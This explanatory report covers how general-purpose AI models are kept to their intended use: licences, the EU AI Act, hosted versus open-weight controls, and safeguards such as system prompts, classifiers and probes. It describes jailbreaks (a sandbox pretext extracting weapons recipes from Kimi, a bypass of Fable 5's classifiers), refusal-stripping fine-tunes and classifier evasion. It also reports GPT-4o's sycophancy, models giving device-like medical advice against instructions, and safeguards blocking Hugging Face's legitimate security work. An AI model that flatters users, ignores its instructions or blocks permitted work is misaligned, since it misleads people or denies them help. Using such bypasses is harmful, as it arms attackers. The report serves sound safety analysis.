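# Whether released AI models keep to their intended use, and what provider monitoring requires

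## What intended use means for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, translating, summarising and writing programs, because its developer trained it on a very large and varied body of data rather than for any one job. Its intended use is narrower, covering only the purposes for which a developer or deployer says people may use it. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and it is also the provider if it makes the model available to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in a product or service.

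Older software could do little more than it was permitted to do. McLaughlin and Holmes recount in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that businesses such as IBM and Salesforce have long run website chatbots that chose from a small set of canned responses. Those chatbots had little room to go off topic, but a chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model has plenty. Some firms that sell these newer chatbots have had trouble keeping them on topic, and one of them, the startup Sierra, apologised to the clothing company Gap. Somebody has to add the limits afterwards, and some methods of doing so work much better than others.

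Those means act on different parts of an AI system. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and change it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. A classifier is a separate program that labels a request or an answer as permitted or not, so that the software around the model can block it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A company might fine-tune a model on its old customer letters to get the tone right, and anyone who holds the weights can use fine-tuning to undo refusal training.

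### Who sets the intended use

A furniture shop might build a support chatbot on one of OpenAI's models to answer questions on its website about orders, deliveries and returns. OpenAI, the shop and the law each help define the chatbot's intended use, but they set different limits.

OpenAI defines intended use by listing what it prohibits. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, bar customers from using its services for weapons development, fraud, political campaigning, real-money gambling or breaking into other people's systems, among other things. They also bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as employment, housing or credit without human review. Customers may generally do anything the list leaves out, subject to their contracts and the law. According to the policy's changelog, OpenAI's guidelines in 2021 included a category of "almost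 always approved uses" and ruled out tools that generate tweets, and developers had to register their applications until November 2022. OpenAI then dropped registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring for violations. Its idea of intended use thus moved from purposes it had approved in advance to anything it had not forbidden, which made monitoring much more important.

Intended use also depends on the customer. OpenAI grants some partners case-by-case exceptions to rules that apply to everyone else, and it allows national security and law enforcement uses only after its own review. The same request can therefore be within the intended use for one account and outside it for another, and nobody can tell which from its wording alone.

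The shop sets much tighter limits than OpenAI does. A visitor who asks the chatbot for a Python script stays within OpenAI's limits, but the shop pays for the answer and gets nothing from it. A visitor who asks for a fake delivery notice to trick people out of their card numbers violates both the shop's limits and OpenAI's.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "intended purpose", which *Article 3* defines as the use a provider intends for its AI system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A clear example would be a customer who hurts his back assembling a wardrobe and asks the shop's chatbot which painkiller to take.

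The legal term applies to a system, such as the chatbot, not to the underlying model. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, without reference to any particular purpose. The "provider", whose documents determine the intended use, doesn't have to be the company that trained the model. A shop that builds the chatbot itself and runs it under its own name is the provider under the Act, although people in the industry would call it a deployer. If the shop bought the chatbot ready-made, the seller's documents determine the intended use.

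Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not settle a system's intended purpose just by writing a narrow one into its terms of service. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses (the ones to which the Act attaches heavier duties), the Commission considers those uses part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The Commission published this text on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation, and the guidelines are not binding in any case, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For one narrow kind of output, EU law already covers more than the intended purpose. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law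 firm William Fry, explains that a new ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable result.

A deployer can change a model's purpose without changing the model. Suppose the shop bought its chatbot from a vendor and later uses it to rank job applicants. If no person reviews the ranking, the shop has broken OpenAI's rule on employment decisions, even though no visitor has misused the chatbot. Recruitment is also one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the shop may have taken on the legal duties of a provider.

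### Off-task use, deliberate misuse and modification

People leave an intended use in three ways, which call for different remedies.

Off-task use is the mildest kind of departure from intended use. Ordinary users ask a chatbot for something else because it is available and free. In *ChipotlAI-Max*, Downes (2026) repeats a story that users got the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to write Python and solve programming exercises, and that some programmers then claimed to have built a coding tool on top of it. The details come from the programmers' own joke project, so they are weak evidence, but they illustrate the pattern. Off-task use often breaks only the deployer's rules, and the deployer bears most of the harm, through fees, embarrassment or bad advice given under its name. Because these users are not trying to defeat safeguards, one that works most of the time prevents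 most off-task use.

Deliberate misuse is harder to stop because the person knows the request is prohibited and tries again after a refusal. This makes a safeguard's average success rate a poor guide. Such people often use a jailbreak, an input written to get past a model's refusals. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes how the AI security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mindgard's researcher interfered with the model's instructions and told it that it was running in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. Over a week of work, the model produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. This is Mindgard's own account, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Kimi's weights are public, but the attack as described did not depend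 on altering them. Hosted models, which run on machines that the provider or a cloud partner controls, can be open to the same kind of attack.

Modification changes the model itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, commonly used data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. If the furniture shop fine-tuned an open-weight model on old customer letters, it might end up with a politer chatbot that also refuses less often, and nobody would find out without testing for it.

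Modifying a model also means that its developer's statements about it may no longer apply. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer tests one model before release. Derivatives, the modified copies that others make from it, might have failed the same tests, and no mechanism exists to test them before people use them. Some providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning as a service, which also lets customers modify a model, but the provider can detect an attack and cut off the customer.

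### Which controls survive a download

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider or its partner runs, which gives the provider nearly all of its control after release. The provider does not have this control over an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights and run them elsewhere. The table lists the main controls.

| Lever | Hosted model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
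|---|---|---|
| Observe | The provider can log requests and look for signs of abuse | The provider sees nothing |
| Limit | The provider can cap the number of requests and filter both requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy can switch off any filter that came with it |
| Patch | The provider can change the model or its filters for every user | The provider can publish a corrected version, and each holder decides whether to adopt it |
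| Revoke | The provider can close a customer's account | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw | The provider can switch the model off | The provider can stop offering the download, and existing copies go on working |

Toh and Jain conclude that a developer loses all its controls over a copy of a model once somebody has downloaded it. That is right for the copy, but many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them as a service, and that company has the same controls over its own customers. Casper and colleagues note that a model can become much less accessible if such services drop it. The largest models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues judge that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Providers of hosted models have less control than the table might suggest. They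 can enforce consistent settings and monitor traffic, but they see little of what people do with the answers. OpenAI could see the text that passes through the furniture shop's chatbot and still have little idea who typed it.

OpenAI has released models in both ways. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Casper and colleagues add that outside evaluation found encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything or agree to the change.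 The problem was a fault in the model rather than misuse, but OpenAI would roll back a model in the same way if misuse got out of hand.

OpenAI has no such control over gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. If the same fault were found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could release corrected weights and ask people to switch. Article 3 of the AI Act distinguishes a "withdrawal", which aims to stop a system from being supplied any further, from a "recall", which aims to get back or disable what deployers already have. A provider of open weights can manage something like a withdrawal, at least from its own pages, but has no reliable way to carry out a recall.

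### What open weights offer, and how far they trail

Developers and users accept this loss of control because open weights have substantial benefits. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, offline if necessary, and so keep sensitive data in-house. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some work on models' inner workings requires, and can check a developer's claims about its model. Smaller firms can build on a strong model without paying to train one, and communities can adapt it to languages or trades that large developers neglect. Tse and colleagues give the fullest version of this list. They write for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open models and so has a stake in the debate. But Toh and Jain, who argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, accept nearly the same list. The dispute is mostly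 over how to weigh these benefits against the loss of control as models grow more capable.

The two sides also disagree about the facts of defending against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the work as a suspected attack. CBS News reports that the company turned to open-weight models instead. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a developer of closed models, replied days later that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. The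 Hugging Face case is good evidence that a hosted model's safeguards can stop legitimate work, but a single incident cannot show how often that happens.

An open-weight model can run on its user's own computers, which keeps data private but also removes outside oversight. If the furniture shop ran its chatbot this way, no outside company would see its customers' addresses or notice if a dishonest employee used the model to write scam emails.

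How much this matters depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, but they rely on estimates from 2024 and 2025, so the figure may no longer hold. A single figure can also hide large differences between tasks. Moonshot says its later open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some advanced closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the gap is anywhere near a year, a provider that restricts a dangerous ability in a hosted model has roughly that long before a comparable ability appears in open weights, which nobody can recall.

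## What licences, usage policies and laws can enforce

A written restriction on a model works only if the user accepts the terms, somebody notices a breach, and the developer has a remedy worth using. Most developers put the terms in an acceptable use policy, which lists the kinds of content and the fields of use they prohibit. The policy is not binding by itself, and according to Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers give it legal force by writing it into their terms of service or the model's copyright licence. Hosted models generally rely on terms of service and open-weight models on licences, which are much harder to enforce.

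### From terms to remedy

If the furniture shop runs its chatbot on one of OpenAI's hosted models, it needs an account, and it accepts OpenAI's terms when it opens one. OpenAI can search the shop's traffic for breaches, and if it finds the chatbot writing scam emails, it can close the account without going to court. The visitor who asked for the emails has probably agreed to the shop's website terms at most, but OpenAI doesn't need a contract with the visitor to stop the answers.

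Providers that can enforce their policies don't always do so. Klyman describes enforcement of acceptable use policies across digital services as uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work when stating that AI developers' enforcement lacks transparency.

If the shop instead downloads an open-weight model, the terms come in a licence file next to the weights, which nobody at the shop might ever open. It is then legally uncertain whether the shop has accepted them. An ordinary open-source licence only grants permissions, and Chae and colleagues point out that such a grant doesn't need the recipient's agreement. But a list of forbidden uses restricts the user, so the developer has to show that the user agreed to it or at least knew of it. US courts have generally been sceptical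 of terms that users could read only by following a link and never had to accept.

A gated download deals with much of this problem by making the user log in and accept the terms first, which gives the developer a record of who agreed to what. Some developers also choose who gets access first. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3, one of Z.AI's models, before anyone else could use it. Z.AI then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. But someone who gets the files from a colleague, or from a copy on another site, hasn't agreed to the terms and isn't bound by them.

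The legal remedy is uncertain too. A developer could sue for copyright infringement, but Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, and there is no settled precedent. The developer could also sue for breach of contract, but only if the user accepted the terms.

Better drafting could fix some of these problems, but it can't help developers detect violations, because they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, call the tools for tracking whether users obey a licence "severely lacking". Open-source software projects can use programs that scan code for components under a given licence. A similar scanner could show that the furniture shop uses a particular model, but it would be much less useful for showing whether the shop uses the model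 to answer questions about deliveries or to write scam emails. McDuff and colleagues suggest that users could report violations publicly, as they already do for open-source software, and that a large organisation might have the staff to follow up these reports, though most academic groups and small companies don't.

Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations of Chinese military use as a sign that such a prohibition can do little. If the allegations are right, it is hard to see what Meta could have done, since it had no account to close and suing a foreign military would be unlikely to work. Public cases in which a developer enforced a use restriction against someone who had downloaded its weights are hard to find. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a modified model that breaks the rules, which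 is quicker than a lawsuit, but it can't remove the copies that people already have.

Licences have some effect. A business that can be found and has a reputation to protect, such as a furniture shop, will probably obey a licence that its managers have read. But the people most likely to obey a licence are also the least likely to do serious harm with a model.

### Use policies, RAIL licences and open-source licences

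Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use and share a model but prohibit particular uses through behavioural-use clauses. McDuff and colleagues count any licence with such clauses as a RAIL licence, including Meta's licence for Llama and Google's terms for its Gemma models. Of the 1.7 million Hugging Face models they examined, almost 650,000 had a licence. They put RAIL licences at 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, at 61.5%. These percentages must be shares of the licensed models, since only about 38% of all the models had a licence.

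McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, which is probably right for the number of models but less clear for their share. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered more than 170,000 model repositories and found that RAIL licences rose from almost none to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The lower figure in 2025 doesn't prove a decline, because the two studies counted different sets of models.

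Popular models matter more than the total count, since most people use those. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy that could be found through the model card (the model's description page), while 61.4% came under permissive open-source licences. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up another 19.2% of the list. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would bring the share of models with a policy to about 40%, but a policy can do little to restrain downloaders who never see it.

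The table compares three families of models as Chae and colleagues describe them.

| Model family | Where the developer puts its limits on use | Position of someone who downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | In a use policy that forms part of Meta's own licence | The limits come with the permission to use the model |
| Gemma (Google) | In a separate policy that the model card mentions | The user has some notice of the limits, and a court might still ask whether the user agreed to them |
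| Qwen (Alibaba) | On a website, with no mention in the model card or licence | The licence, usually Apache 2.0, grants broad rights without any such limits |

Qwen's case is the most awkward because its licence and usage policy conflict. Its licence, Apache 2.0, grants broad rights to use, change and pass on the model, and lists every condition for passing it on. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides any use policy that a developer publishes beside it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate between fields of use, so a developer can't add a ban on weapons work and still meet that definition. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's answers, raise a similar difficulty. Each comes under both the permissive MIT licence and the licence of the model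 that DeepSeek started from, which may contain its own restrictions.

Behavioural-use clauses also vary in ways that matter to ordinary users. McDuff and colleagues find a lot of shared language across licences and give the rules on harassment as an example, but even those rules differ. The licence from BigScience, the research project behind the BLOOM model, forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Llama's policy forbids harassment, abuse, threats and bullying, and Gemma's forbids content that "may harm" people. If the furniture shop used a model to write an advert that called a rival's wardrobes flimsy, it would arguably be disparaging the rival and breaking BigScience's licence, but it would probably not be bullying anyone under Llama's policy.

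McDuff and colleagues also studied 308 licences that people made with a free online generator, which combined ten compulsory clauses with up to fifteen optional ones. Users selected clauses about deception and malware most often, and clauses about death or bodily harm least often. The researchers think users saw such harm as an unlikely result of a text generator, which is plausible, but they did not ask the users. We also can't learn much from these 308 licences about the hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face.

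Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models with a use policy attached as an exhibit, so that the licence and policy no longer conflict. They also propose requiring users to acknowledge the restrictions before downloading and having hosting sites remove models with a record of misuse. These changes would strengthen users' acceptance of the terms and, to some extent, the remedy for breaches. It is unknown whether they would reduce misuse, and the researchers list how to measure this as an open question.

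### When a deployer becomes a provider

Legislation binds people whether or not they accept it. Under the EU's AI Act, the heaviest duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. *Article 25*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out how a company that only meant to use a system can become its provider. If the furniture shop put its own brand on a ready-made tool for ranking job applicants, it would become the provider, although its contract with the seller could allocate the duties differently. It would also become the provider if it substantially modified the tool and the tool remained high-risk.

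For general-purpose models, a change of purpose matters more. A company becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The shop would do this by using its support chatbot to rank job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to discern. If the vendor never stated a clear purpose, it is hard to say whether the shop has changed it.

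The vendor then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Article 25 requires it to supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will presumably add this to their contracts. The shop would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them, which is a strong reason not to repurpose the chatbot. However, a vendor can't rely on the prohibition alone if its own advertising promotes the forbidden use. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, records that the Commission's guidelines to that effect were still a draft when the Act's amendments came out in July 2026.

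The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds fines for vendors that fail to cooperate. It also delays most of the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25.

| Date | What takes effect or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
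| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay may permanently exempt some systems. Apart from systems meant for public authorities, the rules will cover a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, if the shop begins ranking applicants with its chatbot before December 2027 and leaves the design alone, it may never have to meet the provider's duties. Regulators might argue that the new purpose is itself a change of design, but the text is unclear on this.

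### Duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems that companies build on them, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act does not address who is responsible once somebody else modifies such a model. Under the working test, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

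Very few modifiers will reach that threshold, because fine-tuning a large model on a furniture shop's old letters, for example, takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. Removing a model's safeguards also takes little computation, since Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. Somebody who strips the refusals from an open-weight model and republishes it would therefore not become the provider of a new model under this test. The threshold may be a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger.

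Open-source developers get some relief. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to supply documentation to companies that build on their models, but Chae and colleagues explain that this duty generally does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence. The exemption has limits:

- It does not cover models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved).
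- It does not cover open-weight models under other licences. If regulators define open source as the Open Source Initiative does, a developer that writes use restrictions into its licence loses the exemption, while one that permits every use keeps it. The law would then discourage the very clauses that RAIL licences exist to impose.
- It does not remove the need for a contract with companies that build high-risk systems. Article 25 requires a written agreement between such a company and its suppliers on the information and help it needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. How a developer could sign an agreement with every company that downloads its weights is unclear.

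Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models. This approach is realistic, but it leaves nobody with a duty to find out what happens to downloaded copies.

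### Duties that continue after release

Article 72 of the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform once they are on the market, under a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission had been due to impose a standard template for the plan, but under the 2026 amendments it will instead issue guidance with a voluntary one. That guidance need not appear before September 2027, so some providers could have only three months to use it.

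The duty to monitor falls on the provider of the system, who may have had nothing to do with training the model. If the furniture shop built its applicant-ranking tool on a downloaded model, the shop would have to monitor the tool. That makes sense, because the shop, unlike the model's developer, can see how the tool behaves. The duty doesn't help with people who never declare themselves providers.

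Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who built it. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data needed for an investigation. National authorities would normally supervise the shop's chatbot.

The ban on non-consensual intimate images, which also covers child sexual abuse material, comes closest to a general duty to act on misuse, because the safeguards expected of a provider include correcting misuse that it observes or that others report. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, suggest that a provider with effective control over its system, such as through a website, could track misuse within the limits of privacy law. For open-source releases, the recitals call only for corrective measures that are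 reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. The ban also excludes results that require significant technical modification. A provider of open weights therefore has to expect people to try to get round its safeguards, but it is probably not responsible for everything a determined modifier does.

US law adds little. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Chae and colleagues mention, requires developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed the development or deployment of open-weight models. The main federal guidance, a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary.

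## Keeping a hosted model to its task with instructions and filters

Contracts and laws mostly address misuse after it has happened. The provider of a hosted model can act sooner because the model runs on its machines, and so can a deployer that builds a product on the model. Their tools range from a few sentences of instructions to separate programs trained on examples of misuse, and some are much easier to get around than others.

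### The path of a single request

Suppose a visitor asks the furniture shop's chatbot to write a Python script. The shop's software places its own instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of the visitor's message. The system prompt might explain the delivery rules, list the subjects the chatbot may discuss and give a polite sentence for declining everything else. The model processes both together. Its training makes it likely to follow the instructions, but no separate mechanism enforces them.

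Refusal training also works inside the model, but it reflects the provider's prohibitions rather than the shop's. It might lead the model to refuse to write a fake delivery notice if the visitor explains that the notice is meant to trick people, but it gives the model no reason to refuse to write the Python script.

Classifiers work outside the model. An input classifier labels the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a pair. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that defines the kinds of content to allow and forbid, and used it to generate artificial training examples for the classifiers. If a new threat appears, they can change the definitions and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

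When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. A fallback is better for people flagged by mistake, since they still get an answer. But people with bad intentions get one too, so the weaker model needs its own safeguards.

Providers aim their classifiers at serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and are unlikely to build one for furniture shops. To stop the Python script, the shop has to rely on its system prompt or build or buy its own filter.

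### How well instructions keep a model on topic

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested in *OffTopicEval* how reliably a system prompt keeps a model to its task. They wrote prompts for 21 chatbots with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments or helping bank customers. Each prompt described the chatbot's role, what it should and should not do, how to resist attempts to override its instructions, and what to say when declining.

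The chatbots had to answer questions within their job and decline 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it. The researchers also had a language model reword the off-topic questions to look relevant. They ran the tests in English, Chinese and Hindi on 20 open-weight models, and in English on six closed ones. The overall score is a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low, so a chatbot can't score well by refusing everything.

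| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions declined | Disguised off-topic questions declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Mistral 24B (open-weight) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
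| Qwen-3 235B (open-weight) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open-weight) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open-weight) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

The best closed models stayed on topic almost all the time, while most of the others were easy to draw off topic. A shop that picks a small model to save money may lose some of the savings by paying for answers to off-topic questions, which small models were often the worst at declining. Reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering) did not reliably help. Seven Qwen-3 models running in reasoning mode declined only about half of the plain off-topic questions on average, against 74% for the eight tested without it. But one of the seven, the 30B model, scored 88.6 overall, higher than any other open-weight model in the study.

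Models were more likely to answer an off-topic question after answering a previous one. In a two-turn test with a human-resources chatbot, the researchers first asked a disguised off-topic question that the model had already answered, then asked another off-topic question. Llama-3.3 declined 99.6% of plain off-topic questions when they were asked on their own, but 53% when they followed the disguised question. Mistral still declined nearly all the plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%.

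Reminding a model of its system prompt can help keep it on task, but it can also make the model reject questions it should answer. Lei and colleagues added a line after the user's message that told the model to go back to the system prompt before answering. Llama-3.3's English score rose from 54 to 95, but Gemma-3 27B rejected most of the questions it was supposed to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 97% to 57%. In Chinese, Mistral's acceptance fell from 75% to 30%. A deployer would therefore have to test the reminder on its own model, in each language its customers use, before relying on it.

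The off-topic questions were exam questions, so a chatbot that answered one did no harm beyond a tiny cost. Lei and colleagues treat such lapses as a sign that a model will break more important rules too. This is plausible, but their study did not test it. The scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers caution that a high score isn't enough, and they got even leading closed models to answer an off-topic coding request by disguising it further.

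Departures from intended use can matter much more in medicine. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*), tested whether two popular models would give the kind of clinical advice that US law treats as the work of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, had not authorised any language model for this purpose. Both models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios. The 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, reports that they did so despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidelines.

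This happened most often in simulated emergencies, according to *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, a summary from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. That complicates the case for strict limits, because a wrong answer could do the most damage in an emergency, but a bystander with no doctor nearby might also most want the model to ignore its instructions then. The study covers only two models, both available by 2024, so it shows that instructions can fail in this way but not how often they fail now.

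### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They show how much a provider can change what people may do with a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block help in several areas, and gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. It also planned a programme for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

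According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, the classifiers check every request in four areas:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware
- a large share of biology that could serve both good and harmful ends, such as virology, toxicology and drug design
- attempts to distil a competing model from its answers
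- a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models.

The classifiers also check the files, web search results and stored memory that the model uses, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's own apps normally rerun a blocked request on an older Opus model, tell the user about the switch and label the answer. Companies that build on Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns to their software marked as successful, with a code for why the model stopped. If the furniture shop's developer missed this, a customer who asked whether a wood preservative was toxic to cats might get no reply.

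Fable 5's safeguard on requests about developing language models was originally hidden from users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that it would make the model's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, instead of switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its revised system card, the technical report on the model, now says that this safeguard triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as the others do. A visible fallback lets a wrongly flagged user seek help elsewhere, whereas someone who gets a deliberately poor answer may take it for the best the model can do.

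Fable 5 was available for only three days before a bypass of its safeguards led to its withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

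The company argued that the bypass had revealed nothing special, because several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the classifiers failed to block something they were supposed to block, but an attacker gained little. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how hard they are to find out about. A common scale would be useful, although a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores.

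### What classifiers catch, and what they cost

The most detailed published figures are in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic. Its classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People try to get past such filters by disguising their requests or the answers they want back, but this also makes the model less accurate. In tests on hard science questions, one such technique cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

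An output classifier that checks only the answer can miss a harmful meaning that depends on the question. The researchers replaced the older pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question as the model produces the answer. This was safer but cost 50% more to run. To cut the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

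Their final design uses a linear probe, which takes numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe averages its scores over recent words so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a block. Because the model has already done most of the arithmetic, the probe adds almost no computation. It flagged about 5.5% of traffic for a second check by a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For those exchanges, the system weighted the two scores almost equally.

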